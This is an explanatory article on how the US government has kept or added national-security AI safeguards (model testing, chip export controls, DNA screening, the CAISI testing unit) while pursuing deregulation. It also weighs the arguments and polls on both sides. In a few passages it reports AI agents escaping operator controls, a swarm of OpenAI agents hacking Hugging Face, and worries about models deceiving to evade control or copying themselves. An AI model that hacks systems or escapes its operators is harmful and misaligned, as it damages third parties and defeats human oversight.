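# AI safeguards justified by national security, and how they fit a deregulatory agenda

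## The deregulatory agenda and the agencies involved

Since January 2025 the United States government has sought to remove rules on artificial intelligence (AI). It has also kept, and in some cases added, measures it justifies on national security grounds. Federal testers examine new models for skills useful in hacking or weapon-making, export rules keep advanced chips from rival countries, and the White House wants federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. These are safeguards in the broad sense, meaning anything a government or company does to prevent or limit harm from AI. Many concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

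The policy began with the revocation of a previous president's order, and much of what followed makes sense only beside that order.

### Executive Order 14110 and its replacement

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. This one contained eight principles for federal AI policy. The first was safety and security, and others covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

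The most demanding part of Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". That meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and a high level of skill at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control by deception. A company would have to report its training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run it), how it guarded them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

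Until Commerce settled on a better technical definition, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, so the two thresholds covered roughly the same class of developer.

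The reporting section required a company to tell the government what it was doing and what its tests had found, but the company did not have to wait for an answer. None of this amounted to licensing, a legal requirement to get government permission before developing or releasing a model.

Under other sections, Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidelines for red-teaming. Agencies that fund life sciences research were to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that practise synthesis screening, which means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is.

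President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House sent the new order to Congress as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and it lists Biden's AI order as one of 78 items. Its opening section gives reasons for the revocations as a group (diversity programmes, the border, climate policy, inflation), but none that concerns AI. However, Trump reported to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, first declared in 2015, remained in effect. Biden had based his cloud-reporting rules on that emergency.

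Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, but placed no new duties on companies. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser were to identify any actions that conflicted with or obstructed the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to bring two Biden-era memoranda on the government's own AI into line with the policy, and the three advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

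So the order did not reject all Biden-era measures. National security is one of the policy's three stated goals, and the national security adviser was one of the three reviewers. An official who wanted to keep a measure could argue that it served national security.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan appeared on 23 July 2025. Three officials wrote it: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also national security adviser. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, summarised the 23-page plan in detail. Its three pillars are accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure in the United States, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security.

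Early in its first pillar, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA, an online archive of AI law) directs the budget office to work with all federal agencies to identify, revise or repeal regulations, guidance, policy statements and even agreements between agencies that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". The plan also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they rest on theories of liability that burden AI innovation. Agencies that award AI funding are to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before they fund projects there. In December 2025, Trump addressed state regulation again in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

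The word "unnecessarily" matters because Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio recommend new burdens in the same document. They want the government to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks that include cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They want to require every institution that receives federal research money to use DNA suppliers with robust screening, and to enforce that requirement. On exports, they propose closer monitoring of where advanced chips end up, a study of chips that can verify their own location, and new controls on components of chip-making machines. Allies that sell the restricted goods to adversaries could face secondary tariffs.

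The plan's DNA recommendation is close to Biden's but somewhat stricter, since Biden's order envisaged letting suppliers comply by attesting to their own compliance. The plan also keeps the more technical side of safety research. It includes a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and control, on the ground that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Most of what Trump's advisers dropped from Biden's agenda lay outside security and technical safety. They instructed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework for managing AI risk, although CSET observed that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation.

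The plan's recommendations are proposals, as CSET stressed, and they cover only what federal agencies can do. Trump signed three orders on the same day to put some of them into effect. One sped up permits for data centres, one promoted exports of American AI technology, and one dealt with ideological bias in the models the government buys. None was on testing, biosecurity or the enforcement of chip controls. Executive Order 14409, on testing, came more than ten months later, on 2 June 2026.

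### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI to CAISSI

The government unit that tests AI models has had three names in sixteen months. Under Biden it was the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. In late May 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), citing two unnamed sources, that the unit would be renamed within days and that a draft press release left it with largely the same responsibilities. The planned name kept the word "safety".

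On 3 June 2025, the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick's reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This fits oddly with the tasks the statement lists, since national security is the main criterion for what CAISI should examine. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' models and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

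Lutnick was objecting to the use of security as a cover for other aims. Pre-release testing, which examines a model's dangerous capabilities before the developer makes it available, continued after the change. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a broader shift of federal attention from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack. That shift fits the unit's change of name better than its work, since evaluating a model for biological-weapons risk concerns both safety and security.

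The third name came with a change of vocabulary across the government. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Executive agencies must now write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Earlier regulations, contracts and presidential actions keep their wording. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's explanation that morning: "It's not artificial. It's very powerful." The Hindustan Times, in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, connected the new name with the technology's growing unpopularity and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

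In federal documents, "superintelligence" has the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which the order adopts. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, including a modest forecasting program. This can mislead readers, because researchers have long used the word for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

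CAISI accordingly became CAISSI. NIST's web page for the unit, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Older publications on the page still have the name CAISI.

### The agencies

Four federal bodies come up repeatedly in this subject. The Department of Commerce includes NIST, with its testing unit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most export controls on commercial technology. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), within the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks, can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them,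 and helps states and operators of critical infrastructure. The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

The agencies' relative standing has changed. In 2025 Lutnick described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing. The section on deploying frontier models in Executive Order 14409, which the White House posted as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and requires them to consult others, including Commerce through NIST. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for a classified benchmark that will determine which models the order covers. The agencies still work together, and in October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and CISA jointly issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during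 training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal management, noted that NIST presented the practices as progress on a recommendation in the Action Plan.

### Four tools and their legal force

Officials speak of "requirements", "frameworks" and "standards" rather loosely, and the words conceal large differences in what a company may refuse to do.

A voluntary agreement binds a company only to what it has agreed to. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover other frontier companies and provided no public transparency about the tests. Executive Order 14409 also relies on consent. Developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive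 it.

The government can use its position as a customer to set purchasing conditions. Under the Action Plan, agencies should contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A company that wants a contract has to comply, and the government can then enforce the terms against it. The terms don't bind companies that sell nothing to the government.

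Export controls apply to companies whether or not they agree to them. They require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, and breaking them is an offence. They also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, called a deemed export. The controls can therefore limit which of a company's own engineers may see a file.

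Licensing would be the strictest safeguard, because nobody could build or release a covered model without the government's approval. Export licences cover transfers to foreigners, not domestic release. The federal government has no general licensing system for AI models. The Action Plan lets developers decide whether to release a model and in what form, and the Congressional Research Service describes Executive Order 14409 as "stopping short of formal licensing". But the Service also reports that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies considering a voluntary request from this government know that it also has compulsory powers.

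### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which starts the review of Biden-era AI measures |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announces that the AI Safety Institute will become CAISI |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs three related orders |
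| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on cyber defence and voluntary review of frontier models |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by national security agencies |
| 1 August 2026 | Deadline for agencies to define "covered frontier model" and set up the voluntary review |
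| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the "super intelligence" order; six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| October 2026 | CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issue voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation |
| 28 November 2026 | Proposed statutory definition of "super intelligence" falls due |

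## Why supporters of deregulation back some safeguards, and who objects

Free-market organisations outside the government have also opposed AI rules while supporting some safeguards. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the plan for unleashing private innovation and backed its proposals on model evaluation, chip-making components and data sharing among DNA suppliers. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, directed his criticism at European regulation and "excessive state and local mandates", which he told a House subcommittee were squeezing American developers and would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China.

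These positions are consistent, because a person can want the government to leave products to the market and still want it to stop thieves and attackers. Justifying a particular safeguard takes a further argument, and people in this debate rely on at least five. The arguments support different measures, and opponents of testing also draw their best premise from the one about China.

### A lead that rivals can steal or copy

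1. The United States gains from its lead in AI only while China lacks the same technology.
2. China can obtain the technology without inventing it, by stealing models or by acquiring the chips to train its own.
3. Companies left to themselves will not prevent this.
4. So the government should help to guard models and should restrict exports of chips.

Shaun Ee made a similar argument in the reactions to the Action Plan that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published. He wrote that it would be a shame to invest enormously in AI and then lose the investment to theft or sabotage. Charlie Bullock (2025), a legal researcher, states the third premise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, where he says that AI laboratories cannot yet protect their model weights and algorithmic secrets from China. On chips, David Feith (2026) told the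 Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that export controls preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages.

A free-market economist can accept the third premise fairly easily. The company pays for its own security, but a theft harms the whole country, so the company will probably buy less protection than the country needs.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, dispute the second half of the conclusion, arguing that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Peter Wildeford of IAPS called for stricter enforcement, citing a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China while officials were writing the Action Plan. His reply has some force, because controls can delay a rival and help preserve a lead even if some chips are smuggled past them. Officials who accept the whole argument still disagree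 about which chips China may buy.

The argument gives little support to safeguards other than those against theft. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not China has a copy, and a concern with theft gives no reason to test the model for that danger.

### Defence against attack as a federal duty

1. Even a small government must protect its people from foreign attack and from weapons of mass destruction.
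2. Frontier models could help an enemy or a terrorist to carry out such an attack.
3. So guarding against that use is a proper federal task, even for someone who would leave the rest of AI to the market.

Bullock endorses the conclusion, though he does not derive it from a theory of limited government. He writes that giving the federal government the people, expertise and authority to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons "should be a bipartisan priority". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) writes from a free-market perspective. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he approves of Executive Order 14409 because it rejects mandatory licensing, keeps early contact with developers voluntary and emphasises defence. Even David Sacks, a persistent critic of AI regulation, grants part of the second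 premise. He described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

A duty to defend the country makes the government responsible for security but doesn't specify how to provide it. The government could try to meet that duty by repairing its own networks and prosecuting hackers, without seeing any model before release. To justify pre-release testing, supporters must also argue that defenders need a warning before attackers get the model. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since finding a flaw can be much quicker than repairing it everywhere. Synthesis screening depends less on additional assumptions, because a dangerous customer has to place an order and the supplier can refuse it.

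The duty in the first premise could also justify supervising almost all general-purpose technology, because attackers can use almost any of it. Free-market critics stress this problem. To limit the duty, supporters need a separate test of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

### Reliability and faster adoption

1. Buyers, and the armed forces above all, will not depend on systems that fail unpredictably or that an enemy can subvert.
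2. Testing, security standards and research into how models work make such failures rarer.
3. So these measures speed up the use of AI.

Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS applied this reasoning to the Defense Department. He wrote that the stakes of its AI uses are so high that the systems must withstand both unexpected failures and attacks by rival states. He expected the plan's security measures to keep America at the forefront of responsible military adoption. His colleague Jenny Marron argued more broadly that good outcomes from AI need a practical foundation that includes security. *Rapid Reaction*, a collection of comments from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on the June 2026 order, compares safeguards to brakes, which "enable you to go faster".

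The administration has adopted safeguards for military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes the June 2026 national security memorandum, in which Trump objects to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing "to protect American warfighters".

The argument is weaker outside the armed forces. If customers refused insecure products, developers would already have a commercial reason to secure them, and the government would have little to add. Megan Stifel, in the same IST collection, replies that incentives are misaligned and that the country has built its economy on insecure technology. She is probably right about software, but her reply weakens the first premise, because people adopted the insecure software anyway. Unlike most customers, a general can demand proof of reliability before buying. The argument therefore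 supports military testing and purchasing conditions, as well as publicly funded research, much better than it supports rules for consumer products.

### A narrow safeguard now, or a harsher law later

1. A disaster or serious scare involving AI would push officials into broad and hasty restrictions.
2. A narrow safeguard makes the disaster less likely, or at least gives officials a milder response to it.
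3. So a person who wants light regulation in the long run should accept the safeguard.

The closest published argument to this one is Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Rasser says the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies. When a concern arises, he says, officials turn to emergency export controls and private pressure. His main example is the Commerce Department's June 2026 instruction that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

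Later events fit the first premise. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bloomberg reported, in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), that such breaches had increased the pressure on Trump's hands-off approach. By the November elections, senators of both parties were negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The order of events doesn't prove that the hack produced the bill, and it doesn't test the second premise, because the voluntary federal review was not due to be ready until August.

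Opponents of regulation can also argue the reverse, that a narrow safeguard supplies the staff, procedures and precedent for a wide one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in its commentary on an early version of the federal review that government chokepoints expand when nobody checks them. Rasser and the Institute disagree about political behaviour, and neither the June episode nor a general appeal to history shows which is right.

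The argument also doesn't identify a particular safeguard. It supports whichever one would prevent the event most likely to frighten the public, and that event might have nothing to do with an enemy. A fatal accident could lead to a harsh law, just as a terrorist attack could.

### Knowledge that only the government has

1. To judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon or an intrusion, a tester needs to know about weapons design and enemy methods, and much of this knowledge is classified.
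2. Companies and private auditors cannot obtain all of it.
3. So government testing supplies something that the market cannot.

Brandie Nonnecke, writing in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, approved of evaluations that CAISI would run with agencies that specialise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposed licensing but supported CAISI's voluntary tests as an "early alert system" for the government and the public. Christopher Covino of IAPS asked for quicker ways to declassify intelligence that AI companies need.

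Covino's request points to a difficulty with government testing, which is that the government could instead give companies the information they lack and let them run the tests. Government testing is better only where the information is too dangerous to share, such as the design of a nuclear weapon. The case for it is less clear in software security, because private companies already have much of the expertise.

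Secrecy also makes it hard for officials to agree with industry on what to expect, because they cannot openly share the criteria in a classified benchmark, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* observes. A developer that fails a secret test may not learn how to pass it. The argument also depends on the government being able to test competently. Marron noted in 2025 that the government had cut budgets and staff, and Ee and Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, added that CAISI had no basis in statute.

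Even if all the premises hold, they justify only testing and telling the developer the results. A power to forbid release needs a separate argument, because knowing more than a company about a danger does not by itself give anyone the right to overrule the company.

### Delay, and control under a security label

Sacks, who helped write the Action Plan, left his post as the president's AI adviser in March 2026 and has since attacked proposals to make evaluation a condition of release. He told Fox Business in June that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and could lose the race if it created an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before sale.

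Sacks starts from the same premise as the people who want to guard the lead, and draws a conclusion about speed. If a review delayed a release by the June order's full 30-day window, the delay would equal between a ninth and a sixth of the lead he describes. But researchers could keep training the next model during the review, so the company would lose sales and users before it lost technical ground. Sacks's estimate matters much more if reviews take years, as he says they do at the FDA and the aviation regulator.

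In August he criticised a proposal, which he attributed to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He also predicted regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. By November his main fear was censorship. He said regulators who could refuse a release would use that power to demand changes to models' answers on contested subjects.

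Sacks accepts some oversight. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a September article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed Bloomberg's account of an interview in which he said that developers should face product liability for unsafe models. He also called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the companies. His objection to official approval therefore leaves room for outside inspection. However, liability works mainly after the damage is done. It may deter a company that expects to pay, but it offers little protection against a harm larger than the company's assets.

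The other free-market complaint is that a voluntary security measure can become compulsory in practice. Stout, who liked the June order's restraint, warned that its classified benchmarks and federal determinations could still turn into gatekeeping. That would favour established companies and give future administrations leverage over developers. The day before Trump signed the order, the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026) praised him for declining to sign an earlier version.

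Supporters of the order can point to section 3(c), quoted in full by Lawfare, which says the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concluded that the clause "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) disagrees, and its case is stronger on this point because the clause limits only what the order itself authorises. Within weeks the administration had used other means to restrict Anthropic's model and, apparently, to limit an OpenAI model to a small group of American companies. The Foundation's commentary calls the result a de facto licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

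More law would remedy that complaint, because a company can comply with published criteria and challenge a decision that departs from them, but can do neither with a private warning. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore calls for legislation that would bind this administration and the next one. So free-market critics who fear arbitrary power have a reason to support a statute, although it could also include the approval system that Sacks fears.

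### Harms without an enemy

Other critics think the security justification covers too little. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS accept that the United States has good reasons to want an advantage over China, but they argue that the focus on winning downplays the danger to both countries from powerful AI systems operating outside anyone's control. They suggest that the two governments might agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to supervise, such as reasoning written out in ordinary language. Such an agreement looks like a concession if safeguards are justified only by rivalry with China.

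Defenders of the national security argument can reply that it has already broadened. Nobody outside OpenAI ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the federal practices of October 2026 cover such escaped agents. But those practices are voluntary and came after the attack. And while national security can justify safeguards against accidents that look like intrusions, it is harder to use it to justify safeguards against a model that gives bad medical advice to thousands of patients.

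Of all the harms, discrimination fits the five arguments least. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race involves no foreign power or weapon, so none of the arguments applies to it, except perhaps through the fear of a public backlash. Nonnecke adds that the Action Plan might weaken existing protections. Its funding conditions could penalise states that adopt stronger civil-rights or transparency rules for AI, and vague language about "ideological bias" could exclude developers with legitimate ethical safeguards.

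Supporters of deregulation reply that ordinary law already forbids discrimination, whatever tool the employer uses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the light-touch approach in the administration's 2026 proposal for a national AI framework. It noted that Trump's December 2025 order still lets states enforce existing laws of general application. Pointing to these laws is a fair answer to the charge that deregulation leaves discrimination legal, but it addresses accountability less well, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a program made the decision or have any way to examine it.

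Security testing does little to close that gap, since the results go to officials. Oscar Delaney of IAPS found the Action Plan light on transparency from American developers and proposed legal protection for employees who report dangers. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that weakened agencies, contradictory policies and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

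### What changes when AI becomes a security matter

In international relations, "securitization" is the process by which an issue becomes a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy and emergency powers. The theory is about what people will permit once they accept that description, whether or not the threat is real. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can still argue about them.

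American AI policy partly fits this account. Like the Congressional Research Service, Mingyan (Iris) Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, sees a turn from AI safety to AI security. An intelligence agency now leads the work on the classified benchmark. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* compares the government's export-control authority to a "black box" and warns that officials could use it to bypass any new AI statute. The theory predicts exceptional measures like these. The voluntary review fits less well because it depends on a developer's consent and disclaims the powers that an emergency might justify.

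Another group of scholars, associated with the French political scientist Didier Bigo, focuses less on dramatic declarations than on the routine work of security professionals. In their view, it matters who runs the tests even if no official ever invokes an emergency power. If an intelligence agency runs them instead of a standards agency, the methods are less likely to be published, and outsiders have less information for judging whether a safeguard is necessary.

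Lutnick made a similar complaint about the misuse of national security when he renamed the testing unit, and the same suspicion can apply to his own department's measures. The danger may still be real in both cases, but the national security label should not replace evidence of it.

### What Republican voters say

Republican voters are more favourable to AI rules than the administration's rhetoric suggests. The best recent evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. The sample came from a probability-based panel, which makes it more trustworthy than a sample of volunteers. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or "about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence". Of the 515 Republicans, 58% said too little, 31% about right and 9% too much. In February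 and March, 53% had said too little, but the rise could be noise. The question covers regulation in general, so it doesn't measure support for any particular safeguard.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about testing itself in a survey of 1,202 adults from volunteer panels, conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025 and reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents first saw arguments for and against a proposal to require AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care, to pass a government test before use. The test would check for violations of regulations, biased decisions and security vulnerabilities. The proposal was supported by 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Majorities found the opposing arguments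 convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation, but even more respondents accepted the arguments in favour. The Republicans who supported the proposal endorsed testing for discrimination as well as security, which is broader than anything the five arguments support.

The closest match on frontier models is ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026, with a margin of error of four points. In it, 71% chose "Independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems", 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% preferred no testing standards. That question is reasonably balanced, but others are not. One paired a remark by Sacks, "We've got to let the private sector cook", with a promise by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to keep things safe, and respondents preferred Bessent's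 by 71% to 12%. Another offered an FDA-style review, mandatory government approval or "neither", which left no suitable answer for anyone who wanted milder oversight. ARI also campaigns for safeguards, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

None of these questions asked respondents to weigh testing against the race with China. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults of all parties came closer in September 2026. Claims Journal reported that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. The results do not show whether respondents would choose safety or staying ahead of China if they could not have both.

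## The tests that decide which safeguards stay

No official document lists the criteria the Trump administration uses to decide which AI safeguards to keep. The tests in this section are inferred from what officials kept, dropped and later brought back, and an official might reject all of them.

The closest thing to an official test is the standard for the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. His advisers were to look for Biden-era actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" American dominance in AI, according to the text in the Federal Register. The words "may be" set a low bar for flagging an action. The AI Action Plan instead referred to rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and proposed asking businesses and the public to identify them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published that request in the Federal Register in September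 2025.

Both phrases define a test based on the obstacle a rule creates, without specifying how much protection would justify that obstacle, so officials have had to decide that case by case.

### What became of Biden's main provisions

When a president revokes an executive order, its instructions end, but regulations and guidance that agencies issued under it can remain until the agencies withdraw them. This is why Trump needed a separate review. By January 2025, agencies had finished many of the tasks in Biden's order. NIST's red-teaming guidelines, for example, were due in July 2024, 270 days after the order.

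The table lists the main provisions from the Federal Register (2023) and what happened to each. "Lapsed" means that federal agencies did not continue the work after the revocation. "Repealed" means that Trump also took separate action against the underlying policy.

| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers of large models | Compulsory reports to Commerce on training, security of weights and red-team results | No compulsory federal reports; several bills would create new duties | Lapsed, now contested |
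| Red-teaming | NIST guidelines for developers, and federal tools for testing models | Voluntary testing through CAISI; a classified cyber benchmark ordered in June 2026 | Revived in narrower form |
| Synthesis screening | A condition of federal life-sciences funding, which suppliers could meet by attestation | The Action Plan proposed the condition again, with enforcement | Revived, and stricter on paper |
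| Content labelling | A report on watermarks and other labels, then guidance on labelling the government's own content | The Action Plan has no labelling programme, only proposals on fake evidence in court | Lapsed |
| Civil-rights guidance | Guidance on AI in hiring, housing, lending and public benefits | Trump withdrew the policies on which much of it rested | Repealed |
| Testing institute | Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST | Commerce renamed it CAISI; it is now CAISSI | Renamed |
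| AI for cyber defence | Pilot projects to find and fix flaws in government software | A clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute patches | Revived |

Trump cancelled Biden's order as one entry in a list of 78, so the revocation is weak evidence of why he dropped any single provision. Officials' later actions are better evidence. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 are similar to tasks in Biden's order. It did not name them, but the two orders overlap in at least two places.

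Biden and Trump both supported using AI to repair software. Biden told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using AI, including large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm flaws and distribute patches. Both also wanted to measure AI capabilities. Biden wanted benchmarks for those that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, while Trump wanted a benchmark only for cyber capabilities.

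Biden and Trump both worried about attacks on critical infrastructure, but only Biden envisaged making safeguards compulsory. His order envisaged that agencies would eventually "mandate" AI safety guidelines for the companies that run power, water and similar systems. Trump's 2026 order offered rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to defensive tools.

Labelling ended without any such revival. Biden had planned a report within 240 days, guidance on tools within another 180, and instructions to agencies within 180 days after that. If each step had taken its full time, the instructions would have been due in June 2025, five months after the revocation.

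### From safety to security

Official vocabulary changed along with the programmes. Biden's order had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, while Executive Order 14409 does not contain the word "safety". The law firm Steptoe noted that the Action Plan also omits the phrase "AI safety", and that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

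Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, read the institute's new name as a sign of a deeper shift from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Steptoe's lawyers saw more continuity, noting that the plan has sections on interpretability, control, evaluation and weapons risks, all familiar topics in AI safety, and that it mostly handles them through guidance and voluntary evaluation.

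The list of dangers named by the government narrowed between the two administrations. Until NIST finished its guidelines, Biden required developers to report any red-team results on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 list for CAISI named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The words "such as" before the list meant that it could include other dangers, but it no longer named influence or self-replication.

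Federal policy has since returned to a subject close to self-replication. The federal practices of October 2026 deal with escaped AI agents, a problem that is hard to separate from the danger that a model could spread itself.

The administration again treats false or slanted AI output as a proper subject for federal testing, but only when a rival government may be responsible for it. The Action Plan, in the copy kept by AGORA, told NIST to delete references to misinformation from its AI risk framework. On the same page, it told CAISI to study Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

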